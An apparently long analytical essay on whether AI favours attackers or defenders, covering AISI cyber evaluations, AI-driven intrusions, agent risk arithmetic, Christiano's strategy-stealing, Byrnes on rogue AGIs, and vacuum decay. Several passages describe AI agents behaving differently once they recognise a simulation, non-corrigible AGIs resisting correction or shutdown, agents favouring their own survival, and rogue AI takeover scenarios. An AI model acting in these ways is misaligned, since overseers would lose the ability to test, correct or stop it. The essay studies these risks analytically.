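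AI is already good at the second step. The ExploitBench test gives models known flaws in the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser and asks them to exploit those flaws. The most capable models gained the ability to run any code they liked for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart (CAISI). Repair may be further behind. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, February 2026) gave 22.3 percent as the best score on a test of security patching. The exploit test used newer models, so the comparison is unfair to defenders, and AI has probably become better at patching since.

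Installing patches is the step that depends least on intelligence, and slow installation can cancel the defender's gains from every other step. Suppose both sides learn of a flaw on the same day. Attackers need 20 days to write an exploit, the developer needs 10 to write a patch, and a typical user takes another 30 to install it. The user is vulnerable for 20 days. If AI cuts both the exploit and the patch to one day but installation still takes 30, the user is vulnerable for 30 days, so the defender is worse off even though both sides work much faster. If the user also installs the patch within a day, the vulnerable period falls to one day.

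Britain's National Cyber Security Centre now tells organizations to deal with flaws within hours instead of days, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports.

### What does AI change for each side?

Lohn collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in software and nine that defenders do, and considered how AI would affect each. He found no single answer, because AI strengthens some arguments on both sides and weakens others.

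Defenders decide which programs run on their network and which computers can communicate, and they can watch almost anything that happens there, so an intruder has to work quietly. Lohn points out that a defender can easily scan a gigabyte of software for flaws, but an attacker who scanned it on the victim's computer or sent it elsewhere would risk detection. Defenders can therefore often use more capable models than the intruders they face. Defenders lose this advantage when the software is public, because attackers can study it on their own machines.

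AI could also help defenders who cannot afford experts. Large companies employ teams to configure their systems well, but most other organizations' systems are less well configured. Lohn thinks that if expert-level AI became widely available, small organizations might even become harder targets than large ones, since they have fewer systems to attack. This would benefit a decentralized order.

Attackers gain most from being able to try more often. Suppose an intruder has to pass five barriers and has an even chance at each. One attempt succeeds about 3 percent of the time, but 100 attempts have a 96 percent chance of at least one success. Seven more barriers of the same strength would reduce that chance to about 2 percent. If the barriers fail independently, defenders can offset a hundredfold increase in attempts with 2.4 times as many barriers.

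Sometimes a single flaw lets attackers past all of a system's defenses. Heartbleed, for example, let them read other people's private information directly from the servers of many websites, with few other defenses to overcome.

Many people in the field believe that the best attackers can breach any target given enough time. If so, expert AI attackers would often defeat expert AI defenders. But Lohn notes that this depends on many flaws being left to find, and defenders who used AI on a large scale might repair most of them.

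### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI measures how much of an attack AI agents can carry out without human help. Its simulated company network, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers, and an attacker must complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first full completions, by an Anthropic model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added a newer version of that model and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In July, the joint report covered Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

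| Model | Results published in 2026 | Completions in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | July | 1 |

In April, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and Opus 4.6 completed 16. Success rates from ten attempts are only rough, since three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate of about 7 to 65 percent. In an earlier test, GPT-5.5 had two completions instead of three, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

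The network had no security staff or defensive software, its designers had deliberately left a route through it, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once given access.

AISI also tracks the length of tasks that models complete with 80 percent success, measured by how long they take human experts. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, roughly a sixfold increase each year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded this trend. However, the test includes only six tasks that take people eight hours or more, so it cannot measure the newest models well.

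AI agents also carry out attacks better with more computing power. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that performance rose with the logarithm of computing power, with no plateau, so each tenfold increase brought the same improvement. A rich attacker therefore has an advantage over a poor one, but each further improvement takes ten times as much computing power.

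By December, AISI had tested models on a harder network called Zero Energy, which has automatic protection on its computers and no planted attack route. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, according to journalist Vishal Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

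This target was much better defended than The Last Ones, but still easier than it might appear. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that no person or AI system was responding to the intrusion, and that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was also off. An error in the network's setup let the models reach internal systems from the start, so the test is weak evidence about whether they could break in from outside.

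Other tests partly support the view that the abilities are real. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on current, commercially available software with no planted flaws. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular reports that the model succeeded on 63 percent of the easy challenges and 30 percent of the medium ones, compared with 14 and 15 percent, respectively, for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the consulting firm Booz Allen tested models against a defended network, only Claude Mythos reached the end, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*.

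Peter Haigh of the NCSC thinks the newest models could perhaps take over some British companies' networks on their own, and that Zero Energy may be more secure than many of those networks. But he doesn't think the Zero Energy result proves that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization.

### How long is the defenders' head start?

The most capable models are closed, so their developers can monitor users and refuse dangerous requests. Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it in private. The time between a closed model and an equally capable open one is therefore a head start for defenders, if they have access to the closed model and use it.

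In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a closed model from February on short tasks and one from the previous November on simulated networks. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, about three months after AISI announced the first completion by any model. In ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code. The lag therefore depends a good deal on the task and on how reliable an attacker needs the model to be.

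Assuming a lag of four to six months, the NCSC expects open models to match the Astra models' abilities during 2027. That may give developers time to search popular programs for flaws and publish patches, but it is hardly enough for an electricity company to replace its old control systems. Defenders' head start could also be shorter than the lag, since attackers may steal a closed model or trick it into helping them.

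Open models are cheaper as well. AISI estimates that a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with the closed Claude models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At the DeepSeek price, an attacker who succeeded once in a thousand attempts would spend about $1,200 per break-in. For years, a shortage of skilled people forced attackers to focus on valuable targets or use crude automated methods on everyone else. Zhuo and colleagues argue that AI removes this limit, so small and unusual systems that were never worth a skilled attacker's time become worth attacking.

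### Attacks on real organizations

In 2026, AI agents that developers were testing broke into real organizations. Criminals and government-backed groups also deliberately used agents to carry out attacks, often through ARTEX, a free program that an anonymous developer published in July. The operator chooses the goal of an attack, and the agents plan and execute it.

Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that an agent went from searching public code for passwords to taking data from a company's cloud storage in five minutes. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that intruders who mostly used cheap Chinese models attacked customers of a backup service and gained access to more than 2,250 other customer accounts. Many otherwise unrelated victims can evidently share one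 weakness.

Microsoft found no new methods in the ARTEX attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google reached a similar conclusion about such tools in general, finding that intruders still used stolen passwords and unpatched systems, but faster and on a larger scale. So slow patching probably accounts for more of the present damage than any shortage of clever defenses.

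These attacks are also noisy, which makes them easier to detect. In one campaign, attackers failed to sign in more than 151,000 times. But defenders may still respond too slowly. Researcher Florian Roth notes in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that an alert can arrive in seconds, while the decision to shut down an important system may take an hour. He recommends removing every service and connection that people don't need, so that attackers have less to reach.

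An AI defender could make the decision in seconds. But Lohn warns that attackers might trick it into shutting down healthy systems, which could do more harm than the original intrusion.

### Do rising scores mean that attackers will win?

The Last Ones stayed the same while the models improved, so rising scores on it are to be expected even if defenders eventually win. The scores are consistent with both the flaw-search model, in which better tools favor attackers at first and defenders later, and a future in which attackers keep their advantage.

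A better test would let AI defenders repair a network, give attackers and defenders equal budgets, and repeat the contest with each new generation of models. A fall in attackers' success rate with each generation would be good evidence that progress favors defense. A steady decline in the number of new flaws that better models find in programs people had already searched thoroughly would also be encouraging.

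AISI used several advanced models to look for weaknesses in a copy of its own systems, and every model found something worth fixing. Defenders can already benefit from AI, but nobody knows how many flaws the models missed.

### Could software become safe for good?

In a few contests, defenders already have an enormous advantage that better AI cannot remove. A random password of 20 letters and digits has about 7 × 10³⁵ possible values. An attacker making a thousand trillion guesses a second would need about 11 trillion years on average to find it. Each extra character takes the defender almost no effort and multiplies the attacker's work by 62. Lohn counts this among the hard limits that would constrain even a very advanced intelligence.

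Formal verification tries to give whole programs a similar kind of protection. Engineers write a specification, an exact statement of what the program must always or never do, and then prove mathematically that the program obeys it for every possible input. Testing cannot cover every input, because even a program that takes one 64-bit number has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and trying a billion of them each second would take 585 years.

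Such proofs require a lot of expert work, which AI could reduce. Engineers would not have to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because a much smaller program can check every step. Lohn writes that if the proof is valid and its assumptions hold, even a superintelligent AI cannot break the software directly. Defenders can then focus on protecting the assumptions. Like an air filter, a proof also works against attacks that nobody has identified.

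Defenders would still need automated repair for software that nobody has verified. Early access to new models would let them start repairs before attackers had equally good tools, and automatic installation could shorten the period in which attackers can use a published patch to find and exploit the flaw it fixes. Many owners are reluctant to install patches automatically because a bad one can shut down a factory or hospital. Lohn counts this need for reliability among the attackers' advantages.

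### What a proof leaves out

A specification can omit something important. A bank might prove that its software never creates or loses money, but a stranger could still move money to another account if the specification had no rule against it. AI could help people look for such omissions, but no proof can guarantee that the specification includes every rule it should.

Proofs about software also assume that the hardware works as expected. For example, electrical interference between neighboring memory cells can change data that a program never accessed. Lohn notes that hardware flaws can be difficult to patch, and replacing millions of chips may take years. Many encryption methods have a different weakness, because experts believe they are hard to break but have not proved it.

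Old systems are a more ordinary problem. Their makers may no longer exist, and their owners may not know what they contain. The NCSC recommends disconnecting any that their owners cannot scan, patch or monitor. That is good advice for a forgotten website but much harder to follow for equipment that controls a water supply.

Attackers can also get around software's defenses by deceiving someone who has permission to use it. Passkeys help against fake websites, because a device will use each passkey only on the site it was created for. They don't help if an employee is tricked into sending money to a criminal. Replacing employees with AI agents might make deception easier because, as Lohn points out, an attacker could test a trick billions of times on a similar system before using it.

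Since some attacks will probably succeed, Lohn also stresses limiting the damage they can do. Paper ballots, offline backups and manual controls still work when an attacker has defeated every digital defense. Those who rely on AI may lose some of this protection. A car without a steering wheel, for example, cannot return to manual control after an attack, and people who have never run a system by hand may not know how. A society made up of AI agents could keep backups of its members offline, but it would also need a trustworthy way to restart them without the computers the attacker had taken over.

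## What changes when the actors are AI agents?

Bostrom's semi-anarchic default condition describes a human world where policing and global governance are limited and people's motives vary widely. AI agents might change all three, though not always for the better.

AI agents could be easier to police than people in some ways. The owner of the computer an agent runs on can record what it does, test it in simulated emergencies and switch it off, which is more control than any state has over its citizens. But police would have less time to intervene, because an agent may finish in minutes what takes a person weeks, and they could not easily inspect agents that people run in private.

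Powerful actors might also find it easier to cooperate. Two agents could perhaps inspect each other's programs before making a deal, or have their owners rebuild them so that neither can break the deal. But agents that work for rival governments can make only the deals those governments allow.

### Could designers empty the apocalyptic residual?

The largest change is that developers can influence the actors' motives. They choose how to train an AI agent, and they can discard a version that behaves badly in tests. Nobody chose the motives of the one human in a million who, by Bostrom's guess, would destroy civilization whatever the punishment.

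Bostrom sees little hope in changing human motives. With some weapons, one willing user is enough to cause a catastrophe, so the number of people willing to use them would have to fall to zero, which he thinks may be completely infeasible. If every AI agent came from a careful developer, however, there might be no willing users among the agents from the start.

Developers would have trouble proving that an AI agent is very unlikely to commit a ruinous act. To show with 95 percent confidence that the chance is less than one in ten million in a given year, they would have to observe about 30 million agent-years of behavior without seeing such an act. They could do much of this in simulation, but an agent that recognized the simulation might behave differently outside it.

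An agent with safe motives can also come under the control of people who would misuse it. A thief who copies its files can retrain it. Control can also change without theft. Bostrom mentions that the leaders of the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev at one point held all three Soviet "nuclear briefcases". Agents built to obey whoever held the briefcases would have obeyed the coup's leaders.

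Hostile owners are dangerous even when agents work as intended. If agents do whatever their owners ask, the human residual can use them as a workforce. Eight thousand people who each rented a thousand agents would command eight million. Developers can train agents to refuse terrible orders, but an agent that can refuse its owner might also resist correction when its judgment is wrong.

Competition could also refill the residual, though more slowly. Suppose careful agents hold 99.9 percent of resources but grow 10 percent more slowly than reckless ones because they spend some of their resources on keeping others safe. When the reckless agents' resources have doubled 100 times, the careful agents' will have doubled 90 times, and the two groups will be about equal. This takes about 2,300 years if the reckless agents grow by 3 percent a year, or a century if they double every year. The careful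 majority could prevent it by restraining the reckless agents early, while they are still weak.

Designing AI agents' motives would probably help most where the risk depends on only a few powerful actors. Bostrom remarks that a safe first strike would be much less alarming between rivals who felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Developers could give such attitudes to a handful of powerful agents more easily than anyone could change the minds of thousands of fanatics.

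### What does devastation mean for an agent with a backup?

Bostrom measures devastation by deaths or lost output, but deaths are a poor measure for agents. If an attacker deleted a third of all agents and their operators restored them the next morning, the agents would lose only what they had learned since their last backup.

Bostrom's definition counts an event as devastation if it lowers output by more than 50 percent for over a decade. This economic threshold still makes sense for AI agents, but whether an attack crosses it depends on how long it takes to replace equipment. If an attack destroyed most of the world's computers and the chip factories that could replace them, backups of the agents would be useless until someone rebuilt the machines. A society that could rebuild within five years would stay below the threshold.

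Several backups are much safer than one if they fail independently. If an attacker has a 10 percent chance of destroying each of five backups, the chance of losing all five is one in 100,000. But if the same password opens all five backups, the chance of losing them all is the chance that someone steals the password.

Backups could also make war less likely, as missile submarines did, because an agent that expects to survive a surprise attack has less need to strike first. But an agent with a hidden copy also has less to fear from retaliation, so threats would deter it less.

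People can't be restored from backups, as AI agents could be. A war that agents could recover from in a month might kill billions of people, and agents that cared mainly about their own survival might accept that risk.

### What happens when there are 100 million agents?

Even very reliable agents become dangerous in large numbers. Suppose each has an independent one in ten million chance per year of committing a ruinous act, whether through malice, error or a hostile owner. With N agents, the chance of at least one such act in a year is 1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^N:

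| Number of agents | Chance in one year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 9.5% | 63% |
| 10 million | 63% | Over 99.99% |
| 100 million | Over 99.99% | Almost 100% |

To keep the yearly risk at 0.1 percent with 100 million agents, each agent's yearly chance of taking a ruinous action would have to be one in 100 billion. That is a hundred times lower than one in a billion, a level that Sotos suspected human nature makes impossible. If an agent takes a million actions a year, each action's chance of being ruinous could be no higher than one in 100,000 trillion.

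The table assumes that every agent has the means to do something ruinous. If only one agent in a thousand had access to a dangerous laboratory or weapon, 100 million agents would pose the same risk as 100,000 agents in the table, which is 1 percent a year. Restricting access may therefore be easier than making every agent a hundred or a thousand times more reliable.

### Are identical copies safer?

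Agents that share a design do not fail independently. In the extreme case, 100 million identical copies always face the same situation and so always make the same choice. The chance of a ruinous act is then one in ten million a year, the same as for a single copy, but if one copy commits such an act, all of them do.

Independent agents would commit roughly ten ruinous acts every year, and identical copies would average the same number by committing none for millions of years and then 100 million at once. The copies are far safer if a single act can devastate civilization, while the independent agents are safer if civilization could absorb ten acts a year but not thousands at once.

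Real copies would be somewhere in between, because their instructions and memories differ. They could still share a flaw that their designers overlooked, and the chance of that is probably much higher than one in ten million. Suppose each new design has a 1 percent chance of containing a hidden flaw that eventually turns its copies against everyone else. If developers replaced the design twice a year, the chance of at least one flawed design within ten years would be about 18 percent, and every agent in the world would have that flaw.

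Ten competing designs, each replaced just as often, would raise that chance to about 87 percent. But a flawed design would usually run only a tenth of the agents, and the rest could resist. Variety therefore protects a society well if it can survive betrayal by a tenth of its members, but increases the danger if betrayal by a few is enough to destroy everyone.

### Can the majority keep its share by copying?

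A society of agents might fail without any single disaster if the most ruthless among them gradually took everything. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a reason to think this can be avoided. He assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with what people want) could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could use an equivalent one.

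The name comes from a proof about games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any move and then follow that strategy. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player has no winning strategy.

In Christiano's example, unaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and people control the other 99 percent. The people could divide into 99 groups, each as rich as the AI. If the AI finds an excellent investment, every group can make it too. By symmetry, each group should expect to end up with as much influence as the AI, so people as a whole should keep 99 percent of the influence. They need influence they can use for many purposes, such as money or computing power, because they have not yet decided what they want in the long run.

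Christiano does not think the assumption is strictly true, but he considers it a good enough approximation to start from. He lists eleven ways it could fail and thinks the most important is that people may be unable to build AI that serves them at all. Another is that people and AI may differ in patience. If the AI devotes all its resources to gaining influence and people devote only a tenth of theirs, the AI's share could rise from 1 percent to about 10 percent.

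Some strategies work only for the side that cares less about the damage. An AI that doesn't need air or food could threaten to release a plague, and people could not make an equivalent threat. A group with 1 percent of the resources might threaten to destroy the world unless it received half of everything. The majority could not copy that threat, because it wants to keep what it would be threatening to destroy.

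Cheap destruction is a more general problem. Suppose 100 factions each own 1 percent of the world, and each can buy a weapon that would destroy all the others for a thousandth of its wealth. If one faction buys the weapon, the others can copy it. This preserves each faction's share of whatever survives, but it doesn't make anything more likely to survive. Each faction now depends on the restraint of 99 others. If each has an independent 0.1 percent chance per year of using its weapon, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 9.5 percent.

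As Christiano observes, a majority can also stop a minority from doing something bad, so it doesn't have to rely on copying. To stop the minority, it has to act in time.

### How much does a head start matter?

A simple model of two rival agents shows what "in time" means. The leader becomes able to plan an attack L months before the laggard. Once an agent reaches that point, it needs A months to prepare an attack that would disable its rival, or D months to prepare a defense that would stop such an attack.

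The laggard's defense is ready L + D months after the leader starts, so the leader's attack succeeds if A < L + D. The laggard's attack is ready after L + A months, so against a leader who is preparing a defense, it succeeds only if L + A < D. The time the agents took to become capable doesn't affect these conditions if it was the same for both.

| Attack time | Defense time | Lag | Leader's attack | Laggard's attack |
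|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 months | 6 months | Succeeds (4 < 9) | Fails (10 > 3) |
| 4 months | 3 months | Half a month | Fails (4 > 3.5) | Fails (4.5 > 3) |
| 12 months | 3 months | 6 months | Fails (12 > 9) | Fails (18 > 3) |
| 4 months | 12 months | 6 months | Succeeds (4 < 18) | Succeeds (10 < 12) |

In the first row, defending is quicker than attacking, but the leader still wins because it started six months earlier. Both agents are safe only when defense is faster than attack by more than the lag, so close competition protects the weaker agent. In the last row, neither agent can defend in time, so each has a reason to attack first.

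An agent may not know whether it is ahead of its rivals. This should make it more cautious, because if it is behind and spends its time preparing an attack, it may have no defense when the leader attacks. Having many rivals should also discourage an agent that wants to rule. If it has an independent 80 percent chance of defeating each of ten rivals, it has only about an 11 percent chance of defeating them all.

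That reasoning does not apply to an agent that only wants to cause destruction, because it doesn't need to defeat everyone. Adding agents therefore makes conquest harder but makes it more likely that one of them will do something ruinous.

The model also assumes that a finished defense stops every later attack. That may be reasonable for a single kind of weapon, but a new discovery could start the race again, with new attack and defense times.

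### How quickly do dangerous abilities spread?

The lag between leaders and everyone else depends partly on the cost of computing. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of falling costs. The access effect is that more actors can afford a model of any given quality, and the performance effect is that each actor can get a better model for the same money. The biggest spenders therefore tend to stay ahead even as their older capabilities spread to others.

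The access effect can be very fast. Training a program to recognize images with 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power available per dollar doubled about every two years, while better methods halved the computing power needed for such a task about every nine months. If both rates applied to a dangerous ability, the cost of training a model with that ability would halve roughly every six and a half months. A model that cost $1 billion to train would cost $1 million about five and a half years later. These rates may not hold for language models, so this is only an illustration.

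Pilz and colleagues expect the largest investors to encounter dangerous abilities first, because those abilities probably require high performance. They could then use their best models to prepare defenses, for example by finding security flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

In the leader-and-laggard model, a defense arrives in time if D, the time the leader needs to develop and distribute it, is less than L + A, where L is how long hostile actors take to get the dangerous ability after the leader finds it and A is how long they then need to prepare an attack. If L is six months and A is two, the leader has eight months to get a defense to everyone who needs it. That may be enough to repair a popular program, but it is far too little to fit the world's buildings with air filters. Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may favor attackers so much that even superior models cannot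 provide a defense.

A leader can also lose its advantage by releasing an open-weight model, which nobody can take back. Some abilities also have a ceiling, which lets others catch up. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so a richer developer can hardly do better than a poor one. At technological maturity, every ability would be near its ceiling, so leaders could no longer count on discovering dangers first.

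Until then, the order depends on how the leaders behave. A head start that lets a leader protect everyone may also let it disable its rivals, as in the first row of the table.

### Could well-behaved AIs defend the world?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of what people can do. Byrnes (2022) argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that powerful, good AGIs would fail to defend against out-of-control ones in many scenarios. Attack may be easier than defense, people may not trust the good AGIs enough to let them act, and the defenders may lack resources.

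Unlike most obstacles to defense, a lack of trust would remain even if the defenders had better technology. If an AI warned that a rival would release a pathogen within a week, and asked for control of the power grid to stop it, a cautious government would want to check the warning, since a treacherous AI would make the same request. Defenders also have to obey the law, while an attacker can steal money, break into computers and lie.

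Byrnes thinks better cybersecurity, global coordination and a more resilient society are unlikely to solve these problems. He suggests that the only feasible path may involve extreme measures, such as forcibly preventing anyone from creating AGI, building a massive defense system, or relying on friendly AGIs that are not corrigible, meaning they would not let people correct them or shut them down. If people had misjudged such an AGI, they would be unable to take back control.

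A more hopeful view is that many AIs of similar power could hold one another in check. Training a new model takes months, which limits how fast a leader can improve itself, and returns to improvement may diminish. Rivals can also join forces. A leader 20 percent stronger than each of ten equal rivals has about a tenth of the total strength. To outweigh all ten together, it would need to double its strength about three more times than they double theirs. Rivals who see this coming can form a coalition long before then.

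On this view, a world of many AIs could survive a few bad agents, just as human societies survive a few criminals. Human societies contain many dishonest and violent people, but most societies remain reasonably safe because the majority cooperates against them. Developers would also have more chances to learn in a world of many AIs. They could make later agents better if the first ones turned out badly, whereas a mistake in designing a singleton might be permanent.

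These are good reasons to doubt that one AI would quickly take over, but weaker reasons to expect safety. Societies can tolerate criminals because a single criminal can do only limited harm before the police arrive. A coalition with 99 percent of the world's resources can defeat a rogue agent that wants territory, computers or power, because the coalition has time to respond as the rogue grows, but it may not have time to stop a rogue that can cause a global catastrophe with the remaining 1 percent.

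Byrnes's pessimism is therefore most persuasive for weapons that are cheap and hard to stop, while the hopeful view is most persuasive for slow contests over resources. Which view proves right depends less on the number of good agents than on how much harm the worst one can do before the others react.

### Why would obedient agents fight?

Even if every AI agent faithfully did what its owner wanted, owners would still have enemies. Suppose two governments each told their agents to protect their own citizens and destroy the other side. If attack were easier than defense, both sets of agents might succeed in attacking and fail to protect anyone.

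War can start even if neither government wants one. Suppose each values continued peace at 100, the aftermath of its own successful first strike at 80, and the aftermath of suffering one at 0. If a government thinks the other will strike with probability q, waiting is worth 100 × (1 − q) on average, so striking is better once q exceeds 20 percent. A perfectly honest agent on either side would report this to its owner.

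Backups would reduce the incentive to strike first. If an agent could recover enough to make being struck first worth 60 instead of 0, striking would be attractive only when q exceeded 50 percent.

Bostrom cites work suggesting that advances in AI, sensors, data processing and drones threaten nuclear deterrence, especially for states with small and unsophisticated arsenals. Weaker deterrence would bring the world closer to his "safe first strike" example.

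Obedient agents could also help rulers harm their own people. Bostrom imagines leaders willing to kill much of their population to keep power or gain resources. Today this would usually provoke revolts and ruin the economy, but an AI police force could suppress any resistance and robots could replace the workers. He adds that such rulers would often have less reason to kill, since the same police would keep them in power anyway and automation would make everyone richer.

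Rivals who expect a destructive war can usually gain from a bargain. If war would destroy half of everything they own, two evenly matched rivals could each expect only a quarter of the present total from fighting, so any peaceful division that gave each more than a quarter would be better for both. But each side may exaggerate its strength to get a larger share, and a side that is growing stronger may be unable to promise convincingly that it won't attack later. AI agents that could prove their strength and bind themselves to a promise would remove much of this difficulty, provided their owners allowed it and nobody outside the bargain could destroy them all.

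## Would spreading across space protect a civilization?

Independent actors who can neither stop a weapon nor agree not to use it might still survive if they lived too far apart for it to reach them all. Light takes about four years to travel from the Sun to the nearest other star and about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, and nothing known travels faster. An attack launched from one star would therefore take years or millennia to reach the others.

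Many disasters would affect only one planet. A nuclear war, an asteroid impact or a huge volcanic eruption on Earth would leave a town on Mars unharmed, although the town could carry on civilization only if it could survive without supplies from Earth.

Separate settlements protect a civilization the way backups protect an AI agent. If each settlement has an independent 10 percent chance of destroying itself in a given century, and survivors rebuild the ones that fail, the chance of six settlements all failing in the same century is one in a million. The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting on Jordan Stone's *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), notes that the number of settlements only has to grow with the logarithm of time to give civilization some chance of lasting forever. In this example, adding two settlements each time civilization became ten times older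 would be enough, because the risk of losing them all in century t would be about 1/t², and those risks have a finite sum.

### Disasters that cross the galaxy

Stone, a PhD student, replies that dispersal cannot help against a disaster that spreads through space by itself, and that every independent settlement is another place where one could start. He thinks such a disaster is practically certain in the long run unless an extremely effective system of government prevents it.

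Ord combines the two effects in a simple model. Each planet has a 10 percent chance per century of destroying itself and a one in a million chance of destroying every planet:

| Settled planets | Chance per century that civilization ends |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 1% |
| 6 | 0.0007% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% |

The risk is lowest with six planets. With more than about 105,000, civilization would be in greater danger than if it had stayed on one. Ord chose the numbers only for illustration, but the same pattern appears whenever some danger can cross any distance and defeat any defense.

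If people settled 100 billion star systems, each system's chance of causing a catastrophe would have to be about one in ten trillion per century to keep the total risk at 1 percent. Peaceful intentions would not be enough, because the risk of accidents also grows with the number of systems. Ord suspects that the number of independent governments matters more than the number of people, since a well-run star system can keep its most reckless citizens away from dangerous equipment.

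### Vacuum decay

The most extreme of Stone's dangers is vacuum decay. In quantum field theory, empty space is a low-energy arrangement of the fields that fill it, including the Higgs field, which gives many particles their mass. If an arrangement with even less energy exists, the vacuum is metastable, like a ball resting in a dip on a hillside with a deeper valley beyond a ridge. The ball stays in the dip unless something pushes it over the ridge or it "tunnels" through, as quantum mechanics occasionally allows.

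If a small region of space reached the deeper state, it would form a bubble. In a common approximation, forming a bubble of radius R releases (4/3)πR³ΔV of energy but takes 4πR²σ to make the wall, where ΔV is the difference in energy density between the two states and σ is the wall's energy per unit area. A bubble that starts at rest with a radius below 2σ/ΔV shrinks and vanishes. A larger one grows, soon at nearly the speed of light, and changes the effective laws of physics throughout the space it fills.

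Settlements would have almost no warning of the bubble, because light from its formation would arrive barely ahead of its wall. A shield would not help, because the bubble would change the matter the shield was made of. Distant settlements would survive longer, but only until the bubble reached them.

The theory of such bubbles is well developed, but nobody knows whether our own vacuum is metastable. According to Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, the best current measurements suggest that it is, but only if the Standard Model, the accepted theory of known particles, still holds at energies almost a million times higher than any collider has reached. A small error in the measured mass of the top quark could also mean that the vacuum is stable. Even if it is metastable, calculations indicate that spontaneous decay is extremely unlikely over the age of the universe.

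Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, asked 105 experts how likely it is that the vacuum is metastable and received 20 replies. The average answer was 45.6 percent, but few respondents had a definite reason for choosing a number near it. Seven answered between 70 and 95 percent because the Standard Model predicts metastability. Seven answered 10 percent or less, many because they expect undiscovered physics to make the vacuum stable. The other six answered 50 percent, often to indicate that nobody can know.

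### Could anyone trigger it?

Eleven of the 20 physicists thought that no technology, however advanced, could trigger the decay of a metastable vacuum. Five put the chance at 90 percent or more, reasoning that a sufficiently advanced civilization could do anything the laws of physics allow. This sharp disagreement is more informative than any average of the answers. The survey gives an average of 18.8 percent, which does not fit these counts, since five answers of at least 90 percent would alone bring the average of 20 answers to at least 22.5 percent.

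The optimists about technology may be claiming too much. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter on Stone's post, points out that nobody could build a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms, even though physics can describe one, because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms.

Four of the skeptics argued that if anything could trigger vacuum decay, the decay would have happened naturally by now. Strumia's calculations are reassuring about ordinary collisions, but they weaken this argument. A trigger would need about 1,000 Higgs bosons overlapping in a tiny region, and two colliding particles almost never produce so many, whatever their energy. In *High-energy limit of collision-induced false vacuum decay*, Demidov and Levkov (2015) found a similar result in a simplified model with one dimension of space.

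Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, may have collided at the necessary energies as many as e¹⁶⁰ times, but each collision had a chance of only around e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of starting a bubble. Existing colliders are far weaker, so they are safe too. But no natural event shows what a deliberate collision of a thousand Higgs bosons would do. A thousand cosmic rays have never met at one point with that much energy, and although the early universe was hot, its heat also strengthened the barrier around the present vacuum.

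The bosons would need only about 500 joules in total, roughly the energy needed to lift a 50-kilogram person one meter, but concentrating that energy would be hard. In one of Strumia's schemes, a machine fires about 20 million electrons at a single point, each with several million times the energy that the Large Hadron Collider gives a proton. He calls such ideas unrealistic, and small changes in the assumptions determine whether a bubble forms at all. Vacuum decay is a serious hypothesis, but any way of causing it remains purely speculative.

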